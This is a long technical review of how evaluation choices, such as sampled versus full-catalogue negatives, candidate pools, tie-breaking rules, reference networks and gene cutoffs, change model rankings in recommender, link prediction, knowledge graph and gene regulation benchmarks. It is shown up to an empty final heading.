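Yu and Ha recommend full ranking as the main evidence wherever the catalogue is fixed and small enough to list. In their timing test, scoring between 822 and 991 candidates took 5 to 6 milliseconds per test case. They do not claim the same for catalogues of millions.

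### Telling familiar items from new ones

To find out what the models had learned, Yu and Ha divided the correct items into repeated ones, which the user had chosen before, and new ones. They divided the negatives in the same way, into seen and unseen, and tested every combination with 20 negatives. CRAFT-R got these mean reciprocal ranks:

| Correct item | Negatives | LastFM | Wikipedia | Reddit | MOOC |
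|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Unseen | 0.957 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.888 |
| Repeated | Seen | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.303 | 0.667 |
| New | Unseen | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.493 | 0.782 |
| New | Seen | 0.059 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.508 |

Random guessing among 21 candidates would score about 0.17, and ranking the correct item last every time would score 1/21, or 0.048. CRAFT-R is nearly perfect when the correct item is the only familiar one. When the correct item is the only unfamiliar one, CRAFT-R ranks it last almost every time on three of the datasets. In the two middle rows, familiarity doesn't help identify the correct item, and the model does better than guessing but far worse than in the first row.

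Preferring familiar items is sensible because people return to the same songs and pages, but ranking against a small random sample measures little else. On LastFM, only two or three of 20 random negatives are familiar to the user, so a repeated song has few plausible alternatives to compete with. In a ranking of the full catalogue, it must outrank every other song the user has played.

Yu and Ha also removed from CRAFT-R's internal representation the direction that best separates seen pairs from unseen ones. On LastFM, the score in the first row fell from 0.957 to 0.246 and that in the last row rose from 0.059 to 0.657. Scores for new items against unseen negatives changed by no more than 0.07 on any dataset. Removing this direction also cut the full-catalogue score on Reddit from 0.66 to 0.04, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Familiarity is therefore useful under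 full ranking too, and a high sampled score reflects both familiarity and the ability to choose among familiar items.

Researchers in temporal link prediction now often report results for several negative samplers, and the best model can depend on the sampler. In *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026), a new model beats its strongest rival, TPNet, by 13.69 points of average precision on MOOC when the negatives are past interactions. TPNet remains stronger with random negatives, so both models belong in the champion set.

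### Negatives that resemble the correct answer

Language models that rank items can also look much better than they are when the wrong answers are random. *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (Jdidou, 2026) tested recommenders that predict a student's next activity on a learning platform. Each test gave the models 20 candidates, one correct and 19 wrong. In one version, the wrong answers were random activities. In the other, they came from the activities that most often follow the student's last one, or that belong to the same problem set or topic.

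The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the correct activity first, with random negatives before the slash and structural negatives after it. Guessing would score 0.05. "Word matching" counts the words a candidate's name shares with the last activity's name, and "usual next activity" ranks candidates by how often they followed the last activity in other students' records.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Word matching | Usual next activity | SASRec |
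|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.650 / 0.110 | 0.594 / 0.064 | 0.323 / 0.040 | 0.590 / 0.050 |
| EdNet | 0.210 / 0.055 | 0.233 / 0.039 | 0.245 / 0.015 | 0.445 / 0.090 |
| Junyi | 0.420 / 0.165 | 0.568 / 0.177 | 0.745 / 0.430 | 0.795 / 0.465 |
| Eedi | 0.180 / 0.155 | 0.172 / 0.148 | 0.460 / 0.285 | 0.470 / 0.310 |

On ASSISTments, the language model seems strong, but word matching does nearly as well. With random negatives, the correct activity is usually the only candidate on the same topic as the previous activity, so recognizing the topic is enough. Structural negatives remove that clue, and the language model falls close to chance on two datasets and well behind SASRec on Junyi and Eedi.

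Structural negatives also bias the comparison. The evaluator picks them from the top of two simple methods' rankings, so those methods have to rank the correct activity above the wrong activities they score highest. In Yu and Ha's terms, q is high exactly where these methods give high scores. Jdidou points out this penalty and uses the structural negatives to test the other methods.

The winner changed on EdNet, where SASRec came first with random negatives and a linear recommender called EASE came first with structural ones. But EASE won by 0.120 to 0.090, a difference of six test cases out of 200.

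Jdidou's language models were small and, by late 2026, old. Increasing their size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters brought no consistent improvement, but stronger models can do well against hard negatives. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (Lyu and Xia, 2026) compared ten methods on Amazon films, video games and books, using negatives that SASRec had ranked highly for each user. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol came first in all 12 combinations of product type and candidate set size.

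The size of the candidate set strongly affected SASRec's own rank. For films, it was last of the ten methods with 20 candidates and second with 200, although its NDCG@10 was 0.096 both times. Its score barely depends on the size because the negatives are its own top choices. If SASRec ranks the correct film seventh in the catalogue, that film is also seventh in a set of 20 or 200. The extra candidates lowered every other method's score, and GPT-6-Sol fell from 0.307 to 0.099. A reader who saw only the smaller set would conclude that all the other methods improve on SASRec's ranking. With the larger set, only GPT-6-Sol does, by a very small margin.

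### Whether the pool must contain the correct item

In all the tests so far, the evaluator made sure the correct item was among the candidates. A working recommender can't guarantee this. It usually has a fast retriever that picks perhaps 100 items from the catalogue and a slower reranker, which may be a language model, that puts them in order. If the retriever misses the correct item, the reranker can't recover it.

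Wang (2026), in *The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking*, turns this into a bound. With one correct item per user,

expected NDCG@10 = (probability that the reranker sees the correct item) × (average NDCG@10 when it does)

The second factor is at most 1, so the score cannot exceed the retriever's recall. On Wang's Amazon film data, the retriever placed the correct item in its top 100 for 2.95% of users, so no reranker that only reorders that list can score above 0.0295 on NDCG@10.

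Two rerankers given the same 100 candidates can have different maximum scores if one processes only part of the list. Wang's prompts, for example, included only the first 30 candidates, which lowered the language models' maximum score for beauty products from 0.082 to 0.032.

Inserting the correct item into the candidate list greatly raises scores. On three Amazon datasets, the language model Gemma3-4B scored between 0.086 and 0.104 with the correct item inserted, and 92% to 95% lower, between 0.005 and 0.007, on the lists that the retriever produced. On beauty products, its score with the item inserted (0.0856) was higher than a perfect reranker could have reached on the retriever's lists (0.0823).

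An earlier version of Wang's paper stated that nearly all research on language-model recommenders guaranteed that the correct item was among the candidates. Wang withdrew this claim after checking eight set-ups in seven papers. Two set-ups guaranteed the correct item and four used retrieved lists, with one paper, LLMRank, using both kinds of list. The question did not apply to the other two set-ups, because one scored a single item at a time and the other searched the whole catalogue. Wang checked only papers cited in the paper, so these counts don't show how common each practice is.

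When all rerankers get the same list, a user whose correct item is missing adds zero to every score. This shrinks the margins between rerankers without changing which one is ahead, but it leaves few users whose results can differ between rerankers. Of Wang's 500 test users, the retriever found the correct item for about 41 on beauty products and 15 on films. With the correct item guaranteed, one prompt scored 52% higher than another on films. On retrieved lists, Wang could no longer tell which prompt was better. No language model significantly beat the retriever's own order either, although with so few informative users the test could have missed a small improvement.

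Wang therefore accepts guaranteed items for comparing rerankers and objects only to treating the scores as forecasts of real performance. That seems right, provided the evaluator reports the retriever's recall alongside the scores.

The choice of retriever can also affect which users are included in the test. Lyu and Xia kept only users whose correct item was among SASRec's top 200. In their main comparison, Jev, a commercial service, beat Decisions, a similar service from OpenAI, in all 12 settings. When they kept only the users whose correct item a second retriever had also found, Decisions beat Jev for all three product types, even though the wrong answers still came from SASRec.

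Inserting the correct item is also risky if the prompt reveals which item it is. *RecRankerEval* (Meng, Yi and Ounis, 2025) reproduced a language-model recommender whose prompts included a hint score for each candidate, with high scores for the items users had chosen. The version that rated one item at a time beat the versions that compared items. When the researchers removed the hints, it lost its lead, and the version that ranked whole lists did best in most settings.

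### Links in a network

A link prediction model scores pairs of nodes in a network, such as two researchers who may write a paper together, and the evaluator checks whether real links score higher than pairs with no link. Evaluators usually choose the unlinked pairs by drawing both nodes uniformly at random. A node with 100 links appears in 100 real pairs, so the real pairs often contain well-connected nodes, while the random pairs mostly contain nodes with few links. A model can therefore distinguish real pairs from random ones partly by how many links their nodes have.

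A score that uses only the number of links each node has can exploit this difference. Across 90 networks, it reached an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of 26 methods, according to *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026), which takes the figures from an earlier study. That study, *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (2024), corrects the bias by drawing negatives from a list in which a node with k links appears k times. The number of links then no longer separates real pairs from false ones, because this choice of q cancels its effect on the density ratio.

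Recent studies have adopted the correction. The 2026 reassessment runs the same comparison on eight networks with three sets of negatives: all possible negatives, uniform ones and corrected ones. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) matches negatives by number of incoming links in its main benchmark.

HeaRT, a 2023 benchmark, uses simple heuristics to select hard negatives, such as pairs with similar neighborhoods. *TGSBM* (2026) notes that HeaRT lowers the scores of all methods and can reverse their order. In its own HeaRT results, simple heuristics ranked between 9.8 and 12.8 on average, which *TGSBM* interprets as complete failure. Some of the drop may come from the design, since heuristics also choose the negatives, as in Jdidou's structural test.

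HeaRT also takes a lot of computation because each real link needs its own set of negatives. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) found that it took too much to use throughout on one large dataset, so the researchers picked the best version of their model under the original benchmark and used HeaRT only for the final test.

### Known facts as false negatives

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (France, has city, Lyon). To test a model, the evaluator hides the last part and has the model rank every entity in the graph as a possible answer. Many questions have several right answers. If the hidden answer is Lyon, Paris and Marseille are also correct, so a model that ranks them above Lyon has not made a mistake.

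Most evaluators remove every other answer that the graph lists as true, a convention called the filtered setting. As *BoxLitE* (2026) explains, a high score for a known fact does not indicate a wrong inference. Filtering can reverse the order of two models. Suppose the query asks for a city in France, the test answer is Lyon, and the graph already lists Paris and Marseille as correct. One model ranks Paris, Marseille and Lyon first, second and third, and another ranks Berlin first and Lyon second. Without filtering, the second model ranks Lyon higher. With filtering, the first model does, because Paris and Marseille are removed and Lyon moves to first place. The filter can't remove true facts that are missing from the graph, so these still count as errors.

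The rest of the candidate set still varies between studies. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) ranks each correct entity against only 50 random ones, filters within that sample, and averages the results of five draws. Averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. *TRIAGE* (2026) proposes an extra score that is calculated using only entities of a suitable type, so a question about a city does not include people among the wrong answers.

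### Tied scores

Even with a fixed candidate set, the evaluator has to decide how to rank the correct item when some wrong ones get the same score. Many programs put the correct item first in the list and then use a sort that keeps tied items in their original order. The correct item therefore ranks above every wrong item it ties with, and a model that gave every candidate the same score would get a perfect result.

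Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* that listing the correct entity ahead of wrong ones with the same score had inflated several published results. On a standard knowledge graph, the neural network CapsE gave an average of 197 wrong entities the same score as the correct one, because most of its internal units output zero. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.511, the highest of six models, when the correct entity was listed first, but fell to 0.150, the lowest, when the correct entity was placed at random. An older model, ConvE, almost never produced ties and scored 0.324 wherever the correct entity was placed.

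Evaluators have since adopted several rules for ranking a correct answer that ties with other candidates. *GLIDR* (2025) breaks ties at random. *DuetGraph* (2025) uses the strictest rule, which places the correct answer below everything tied with it, and reports that a lenient rule would change its mean reciprocal rank by at most 0.3%. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) describes a rule that gives the correct answer the average rank of its tied group.

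Random tie-breaking and average ranks both sound fair but can give different scores. If all 31 candidates tie, the average rank is 16, so Recall@10 is 0. Random tie-breaking puts the correct item in the top ten with probability 10/31, so the expected Recall@10 is about 0.32.

Recommender evaluations have the same problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, derive the expected score under random tie-breaking. If a candidates score higher than the correct item, and t candidates (including the correct one) share its score, then

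expected Recall@k = min(t, k − a) / t, or 0 if a ≥ k

expected NDCG@k = (1 / t) × the sum of 1 / log₂(r + 1) for ranks r from a + 1 to the smaller of a + t and k

Guo and colleagues tested two deliberately simple scores on MovieLens, each time with one correct film and 30 negatives. One score counted the tags that a film shared with the user's history, and the other was the film's popularity. With the correct film first in the list, tag overlap had the higher NDCG@10, at 0.838 to popularity's 0.591. When a fixed pseudo-random rule broke the ties, popularity ranked higher, at 0.591 to 0.233. The models, candidates and scores were the same in both cases. Guo and colleagues do not estimate how often ties affect complete recommenders.

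For many models, the choice of tie rule probably has no effect. In *Candidate-dependent residual routing trades top-of-list accuracy for recall in sequential recommendation*, two of the same researchers, Chen and Li (2026), rescored 15 trained recommenders on a full catalogue of 40,749 cosmetics-shop products. All top-ten metrics were identical under their usual tie rule and five alternatives. Ties are a greater risk when a model can give only a few different scores, as when a language model rates each film from 1 to 5.

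## Choosing gene pairs and reference networks in gene regulation benchmarks

A gene regulation benchmark has a single long list of gene pairs, many of them correct, whereas recommender tests usually give each user a separate list with one correct item. Shortening the gene list therefore changes the proportion of correct pairs as well as the wrong answers. The evaluator also chooses which published network to use as the reference for correct pairs. When Kendiukhov varied these choices, changing the candidate set reversed about one in six comparisons between methods, and changing the reference network reversed about one in three.

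### From cells to a ranked list of pairs

The data is a table of gene activity with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. A method gives every ordered pair of genes a score for how likely the first is to control the second. The simplest score is the correlation between the two genes' activity across cells. GENIE3 uses a large set of decision trees to predict each gene's activity from that of the others, then scores the others by how much each contributed to the prediction. Some researchers instead use the attention weights between genes in scGPT, a transformer trained on single-cell data, as the scores.

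For the comparison with a reference network, Kendiukhov used three candidate sets:

- every ordered pair of measured genes
- pairs whose first gene, the source, is a known transcription factor
- pairs whose source and target both appear in the reference network

Candidate sets can differ enormously in size. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses 1,930 genes, which form about 3.7 million ordered pairs. Only 51 of these pairs appear in TRRUST, a database of regulatory links collected from the literature, so the base rate is about 0.0014%. If those 51 links involved 20 transcription factors and 40 targets, keeping only pairs that start with one of the 20 factors would leave about 38,600 candidates and a base rate of 0.13%. Also requiring one of the 40 targets would leave 800 candidates and a base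 rate of 6.4%. Together, the two restrictions would raise the base rate more than 4,000-fold while keeping the same 51 correct pairs.

The choice of candidate pairs also affects which abilities improve a method's score. When all gene pairs are candidates, a method scores better if it can recognize which genes are transcription factors, even if it cannot tell their targets apart. Correlation gives A–B and B–A the same score, but usually only one of them is in the reference, so nearly every correct pair is tied with an incorrect one. Requiring the source gene to be a transcription factor removes most of these incorrect pairs, which can move correlation up the ranking of methods.

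The narrowest set has another justification. The 2026 thesis *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* points out that a pair missing from a reference usually reflects a lack of evidence, not proof that one gene doesn't control the other. If nobody has studied a transcription factor, all its real links count as wrong answers in the widest set. The narrowest set leaves that factor out, but then a method that is good at finding links for unstudied genes gets no credit for it.

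### How often the order changed

Kendiukhov used existing results for six methods on human kidney, lung and immune cells. The methods were GENIE3, the related GRNBoost2, the SCENIC pipeline, scGPT's attention weights and two random baselines. Six methods form 15 pairs, and the order of each pair can reverse between any two of the three candidate sets. Across three tissues, that gives 135 possible reversals.

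| What changed | Reversals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | 22 of 135 | 16.3% | 11.0–23.4% |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% | 13.5–26.7% |
| Reference network | 34 of 106 | 32.1% | 24.0–41.5% |

A fourth test, which changed the rules for matching gene names, produced no reversals. For comparison, Kendiukhov randomly shuffled the scores among the methods 5,000 times within each candidate set. The average reversal rate was 50%, and 95% of the shuffles gave rates between 38.5% and 61.5%. The real rankings are much more stable. A reversal rate of 16.3% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.67, and 32.1% to a tau of 0.36.

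Reversal rates varied widely around the averages. In immune cells, moving from all gene pairs to the narrowest set reversed the order of 6 of the 15 method pairs (40%). In kidney cells, moving from the middle set to the narrowest reversed none. Rankings also carried over less well between tissues as the candidate set narrowed, with 4.4% of comparisons reversing among all gene pairs, 22.2% in the middle set and 31.1% in the narrowest.

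The reversals behind these percentages are not all independent. Barring ties, if two methods change order among three tissues, they have one order in two tissues and the opposite order in the third, which always gives two reversals in the three comparisons between tissues. The 4.4% therefore comes from one method pair out of 15, the 22.2% from five and the 31.1% from seven. The trend is clear, but the 95% intervals are probably too narrow because they treat linked comparisons as independent.

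Kendiukhov calls the choice of reference the dominant source of instability, but the reference test covered only immune cells, where the candidate set also mattered most. Each of the six reversals between the widest and narrowest sets in immune cells implies another involving the middle set, so immune cells account for at least 12 of the 22 candidate set reversals. With 45 comparisons in immune cells, their reversal rate is between 27% and 49%. The 32% rate for reference networks falls within this range.

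The random baselines make the rates harder to interpret because they appear in 9 of the 15 method pairs. One of these pairs compares the two random baselines, which should swap places about half the time if each evaluation draws new scores. That would account for four or five of the 22 candidate set reversals. The other eight pairs compare a random baseline with a real method. These pairs would rarely reverse, lowering the average rate, if the real methods clearly beat chance, but would reverse often and raise it if the real methods were close to chance. Kendiukhov does not break the counts down by method pair, so the reversal rate among the four real methods alone could be anything from 0 to 41% (22 of 54 comparisons).

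Some of these methods perform close to chance in other tests. In Kendiukhov's study of attention, five approaches, including GENIE3, GRNBoost2 and attention weights, had AUCs between 0.518 and 0.526 on brain tissue, where guessing would score 0.5. With margins this small, a different sample of cells might reorder the methods.

### Splitting the margin into two parts

Kendiukhov also tried to explain the candidate set reversals. As described earlier, the margin between two methods is b × g, where b is the base rate and g is the gap between their scores after dividing by the base rate. When the candidate set changes, the margin changes by

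(b₂ − b₁) × g₁ + b₂ × (g₂ − g₁)

Kendiukhov calls the first part the base-rate term and the second the discrimination term. The discrimination term worked against the original margin in every reversal, while the base-rate term did so in none. Kendiukhov concludes that reversals happen because the methods' ability to tell true links from false ones changes, and presents this as a challenge to the common assumption that the base rate is responsible.

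But the definitions guarantee both percentages for any set of reversals. Since g is the margin divided by a positive number, it always has the same sign as the margin. If the margin changes sign, g does too, so g₂ − g₁ must have the opposite sign to the original margin, which accounts for the 100%. Restricting the candidates raises the base rate, so b₂ − b₁ is positive and the base-rate term has the same sign as the original margin, which accounts for the 0%.

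Kendiukhov also reports that the discrimination term averaged 1.54 times the size of the base-rate term. This ratio is always above 1 when a reversal accompanies a rise in base rate, because the size of the discrimination term is b₂ times the sum of the two gaps' sizes, while that of the base-rate term is a smaller number, b₂ − b₁, times the size of the first gap alone.

An invented example shows how little the split reveals about causes:

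| Candidate set | Base rate | AUPR of A | AUPR of B | Margin | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +0.02 | +2.0 |
| Restricted | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.5 |

When the evaluator goes from all pairs to the restricted set, the base-rate term is +0.38 and the discrimination term is −0.50, so discrimination seems to cause the reversal. When the evaluator uses the same scores but swaps the order of the two sets, the original margin is −0.10, the base-rate term is +0.095 and the discrimination term is +0.025. Both terms now oppose the original margin, and the base rate seems to matter almost four times as much as discrimination.

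The paper's appendix gives a second version of the formula, (b₂ − b₁) × g₂ + b₁ × (g₂ − g₁), and describes it as equally valid. With this version, the base-rate term works against the original margin in every reversal that follows a restriction, which is the opposite of the result in the main text.

Kendiukhov is still right that adjusting scores for the base rate won't prevent ranking reversals. Many gene network benchmarks, including the one in *scMultiSim*, divide AUPR by the base rate. This makes scores easier to interpret, but dividing two methods' scores by the same number can't change which is higher.

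### When the base rate alone changes the winner

The base rate can change how methods rank even when their ability to recognize links stays the same, as with the two classifiers in the first section. Suppose method A accepts 90% of true links and 1% of false ones, while method B accepts 80% of true links and 0.1% of false ones.

| Share of candidates that are true links | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
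| 20% | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| 0.1% | 0.151 | 0.572 |

When 1,000 of a million gene pairs are true, model A finds 900 of them but also accepts 9,990 false pairs, while model B finds 800 and accepts 999 false pairs.

Kendiukhov's formula also attributes this reversal to discrimination. When the base rate rises from the lower value to the higher one, the base-rate term is −83.6 and the discrimination term is +84.1, although F1 can't exceed 1. The two terms sum to the correct change in margin, +0.46. But the name "discrimination term" is misleading here, because both methods accept the same shares of true and false links as before.

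An evaluator can test whether a reversal comes from the base rate or the kind of pairs in the narrow set by randomly discarding false pairs from the widest set until its base rate matches the narrow set's. If the methods swap places after this step, the base rate is enough to explain the reversal. If they swap only on the actual narrow set, the cause is the kind of pairs it contains. Kendiukhov did not run this test, so the reversal counts don't show which cause was more common.

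A very low base rate can also make one metric improve while another gets worse. In the data with 51 true links among 3.7 million pairs, Kendiukhov kept scGPT's top 100 targets for each gene, or 193,000 predicted links. Even if these had included all 51 true links, F1 would have been only about 0.0005. When the number of cells rose from 200 to 1,000, F1 fell in all nine combinations of model size and random seed, which on its own would suggest that more data made the predictions worse. But AUC, which uses the full ranking, rose from 0.858 to 0.925 on average.

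### Reference networks based on binding and on effects

A reference network depends on the type of experiment used to build it. ChIP experiments find where a transcription factor attaches to DNA. Other experiments silence or remove the factor and measure which genes change their activity. The two methods produce different networks because a factor can attach near a gene without affecting it, and silencing a factor can affect a gene indirectly through several others.

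McCalla, Siahpirani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying strengths and weaknesses of methods for computational network inference*, compared both types, plus a third network containing only the links found in both. They tested methods on seven single-cell datasets from yeast, mice and humans. These methods had the best median ranks, with F-score (another name for F1) calculated on each method's 5,000 highest-scoring pairs:

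| Reference | Best by AUPR | Best by F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing or removal | SILGGM, correlation, LEAP | Correlation, PIDC, SCENIC |
| Binding | SCENIC, SCODE, correlation | MERLIN, SCENIC, PIDC |
| Links in both | Correlation, SCENIC, PIDC | Correlation and PIDC, then SCENIC and MERLIN |

Only simple correlation ranks in the top three by AUPR for every reference. Across all methods, the correlation between the binding and silencing rankings was 0.07 for AUPR, 0.41 for F-score, and 0.55 for the number of transcription factors whose targets a method predicted significantly better than chance. McCalla and colleagues also found that rankings varied more between references than between datasets, which independently supports Kendiukhov's finding that the reference matters. However, many of the AUPR scores were close to those of random networks, so some of the disagreement is probably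 noise.

McCalla and colleagues removed every pair containing a gene that was absent from the reference network, so changing the reference also changed the candidate set and the base rate. Their comparison therefore shows how much the model ranking depends on the reference and the candidate set together. To isolate the effect of the reference, an evaluator would have to score only genes that appear in all of the networks.

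The name of a benchmark doesn't always identify the reference either. BEELINE, a widely used benchmark, provides three kinds, which *PSGRN* describes as binding data from the same or a similar cell type, general databases of regulatory links, and STRING, a network of genes with related functions. STRING includes links unrelated to switching genes on or off. *FlowGRN* (2026) reports results on BEELINE but replaces its reference networks, which had not changed since 2020, with links from the CollecTRI and DoRothEA databases. BEELINE had already drawn on DoRothEA. The update is sensible, but it means *FlowGRN*'s scores aren't comparable with earlier BEELINE results.

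*FlowGRN* also warns that one of BEELINE's standard metrics, the early precision ratio, depends on how many links the reference contains. The evaluator takes as many top-ranked pairs as there are true links, calculates the share that are correct, and divides it by the share of true links among all candidates. With 10 true links among 10,000 candidates, one correct pair in the top ten gives a ratio of 100, and two give 200. If half the candidates are true, a perfect method scores only 2. Averaging these ratios across datasets gives far more weight to sparse networks, where one lucky prediction can change which model ranks first.

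Some recent papers report how often their method ranks first. *Inferring Gene Regulatory Networks From Single‐Cell RNA Sequencing Data* tested its method, RegGAIN, in 42 combinations of dataset, reference and metric. RegGAIN ranked first in 67% of them and in the top three in 95%. These percentages are more informative than a single average because they show that another method ranked first in about a third of the combinations.

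geneRNIB, a benchmark with a continually updated leaderboard, takes a different approach. Because no definitive network exists, it checks whether an inferred network helps to predict what happened in experiments that disturbed the cells. It uses eight metrics, and includes a random network and a correlation network for comparison. This reduces the dependence on incomplete databases, but the evaluator still has to decide how to combine the eight metrics into one ranking.

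The rules for choosing test genes can determine which methods a benchmark can include. In *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) test on pairs in which neither gene appeared in the training data, sometimes in a new dataset. Models pretrained on many datasets can make predictions under these conditions without retraining, but traditional methods that learn from one dataset's measurements can't.

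### Which reversals are mistakes

The ranking of two methods can reverse between a binding network and a silencing network without either ranking being wrong, because the networks measure different things. A researcher predicting which genes will respond to a drug that blocks a transcription factor should prefer the method that does better on silencing data, while one mapping where the factor attaches to DNA should prefer the method that does better on binding data. Neither method should be cited as the best for both uses.

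The same applies to some ranking reversals caused by changing the candidate set. A laboratory that already knows its transcription factor and wants to find the targets has little use for a ranking based on all gene pairs, since much of a model's score may reflect its ability to recognize transcription factors. A laboratory looking for unknown regulators needs the wider set. Kendiukhov similarly argues that the protocol partly defines the biological question.

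Model rankings that reverse between tissues are harder to interpret. Kidney and immune cells use different transcription factors, so a method may really be better at one than the other. But scoring against a general database counts a link as correct even in tissues where it is inactive, and that could also change the ranking.

Other reversals aren't evidence about biology, such as when two random baselines swap places or when real methods differ by less than the variation between samples. A reference can also be unsuitable for the cells. The highest reversal rate Kendiukhov reports for any pair of references, 42.9%, came from switching between a network labeled "Beeline GSD" and a combination of DoRothEA and TRRUST. In BEELINE, GSD refers to a small model of how embryos develop ovaries or testes. If Kendiukhov used that network, it is hard to defend as a standard for immune cells, and these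 reversals don't show that two reasonable references disagree.

### Negatives in other genomic tests

Researchers who predict the effects of silencing a gene can also choose negatives that are too easy. Genes whose activity varies a lot are more likely to respond to any disturbance, so a method can do well by favoring them. Kendiukhov used Geneformer, another transformer trained on single-cell data, to predict which genes would respond in human retinal cells. Its attention weights had an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.658 for correlation. A score based only on each gene's variance, ignoring which gene was silenced, reached 0.866.

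Kendiukhov then compared each responding gene with nonresponding genes of similar average activity, variance and number of zero readings. The AUCs fell to 0.568 for attention and 0.561 for correlation. Attention still ranked higher, but its lead shrank from 0.089 to 0.007. Most of that lead had come from properties of individual genes rather than information about which gene affects which.

Immune receptor tests have a more basic problem, which is that researchers have confirmed few true negatives. T cells carry receptors that recognize epitopes, small protein fragments displayed on other cells. Databases list receptors that bind particular epitopes but rarely list those that don't. *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity* (Gfeller, Racle and Roessner, 2026) describes two ways to create negatives. Random negatives are receptors from people's blood whose targets are unknown. Swapped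 negatives are receptors known to bind a different epitope.

Testing with random negatives resembles the real task of searching a patient's receptors for the few that bind. But random negatives often come from different laboratories than the positives, so a model can learn to recognize the laboratory's methods instead of binding. Swapped negatives were meant to solve this, but they create another shortcut. If many of them bind the same well-studied epitope, a model can learn to recognize those receptors and label them negative without learning anything about the epitope whose binding it is supposed to predict. Both shortcuts raise the measured accuracy when similar negatives appear in training and testing.

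The sources differ on how many false negatives this creates. Gfeller and colleagues consider the risk small for both types. *Machine Learning for TCR Repertoire Epitope Annotation and Pattern Discovery* warns that random receptors can include real binders when many people's T cells recognize the epitope. *Computational immunogenicity prediction for mRNA vaccines* raises the same concern about swapped pairs and reports that the choice of negatives materially changes measured accuracy.

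*NetTCR-2.1* tested the effect of the choice of negatives by training one model on swapped negatives, one on receptors that had failed to bind any of 50 tested targets, and one on both. The model trained on both beat the swapped-only model when the test negatives were receptors that had failed to bind, and beat the model trained only on nonbinding receptors when the test negatives were swapped. Testing on only one type of negative could therefore miss a weakness that the other would reveal. These results compare versions of one model, so they don't show how often the choice of negatives reverses the order of competing methods.

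Testing on new epitopes can change which type of method looks best. Many models that use only receptor and epitope sequences had seemed to work on epitopes absent from their training data, but Gfeller and colleagues report that independent benchmarks did not confirm this. The recent IMMREP25 competition used epitopes with no known receptors in public databases. Every method that scored the sequences directly failed, while some that first predicted the three-dimensional structure had predictive power for some epitopes.

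## Choosing how many genes to score when models predict the effect of silencing a gene

When a model predicts how silencing one gene affects a cell, the evaluator chooses how many of the other genes to score. With most metrics, this choice changes which model ranks first in up to a third of tests. With one metric, it does so in almost nine out of ten tests, partly because the evaluation treats copies of a single prediction as separate cells.

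### Top 20, top 1,000 or every gene

Biologists call silencing a gene, or disturbing a cell in some other way, a perturbation. After each perturbation they measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Doing this for every gene in every type of cell would cost too much, so researchers want models that predict the results of experiments nobody has run.

Most genes hardly respond to any one perturbation, which makes the choice of genes important. Suppose silencing a gene changes 20 of 10,000 others by 2 units each and leaves the rest alone. Model A predicts no change anywhere. Model B is off by 0.1 on every gene. Model C predicts the 20 real changes perfectly but also predicts a change of 2 units in 1,000 genes that stayed the same. These are their mean squared errors:

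| Model | All 10,000 genes | Top 20 genes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.008 | 4.000 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.000 |

The order reverses because scoring every gene rewards A for predicting no change, while scoring only the genes that changed ignores C's 1,000 false alarms. An evaluator can instead score the most active genes, which can be chosen without knowing which ones responded, but this may leave out some that did.

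Published papers use all three. Panagopoulos and colleagues report that the paper introducing GEARS, a neural network that uses a graph of known gene functions, measured error on the 20 genes that changed most. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used the 1,000 most active genes. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, which introduced a neural network called LPM, used all genes.

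Changing the number of genes scored doesn't always change how real models rank. On one dataset, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports the correlation between predicted and measured changes for three models: GEARS, a simpler neural network, and a flow-matching model. In that order, the correlations are 0.076, 0.117 and 0.207 across all genes, and 0.148, 0.204 and 0.266 on the top 20. Every score is higher on the top 20, but the ranking is the same.

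### How often the winner changes

Panagopoulos and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets. They divided the silenced genes in each dataset into five groups, or folds, and tested the models on one group at a time after training on the others. For each silenced gene, they listed the genes that had changed significantly, from the largest change to the smallest, and scored the models at cutoffs of 50, 100, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 genes.

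The evaluations scored models on mean squared error, correlation, and two measures of whether a model lists the right genes, Overlap@N and Precision@N. Increasing the number of genes scored from 50 to the largest cutoff changed the top method on Precision@N in 26 of 30 evaluations (86.7%) and moved methods by 2.58 places on average. On the other three metrics, the top method changed in at most 33.3% of evaluations, and methods moved by less than one place on average. Agreement between the Precision@N and Overlap@N rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, fell from 0.83 at 50 genes to 0.03 at 4,000.

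The other metrics are stable partly because they score only genes that change significantly. If silencing a gene significantly changes only 100 others, these metrics score the same 100 genes at every cutoff from 100 up. Only about one perturbation in five had at least 1,000 significant changes. The smallest cutoff was 50, so the results don't show what happens when an evaluator switches from the top 20 genes to all of them.

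The researchers also ran a permutation test for consistent changes in ranking across datasets, and only Precision passed. Twelve of its 15 comparisons between cutoffs had a p-value of 0.03125, the lowest possible with six datasets. After correction for multiple tests, a metric could pass only if at least ten of its comparisons reached that minimum, so the test could easily have missed real changes in the other three metrics.

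### One prediction counted as many cells

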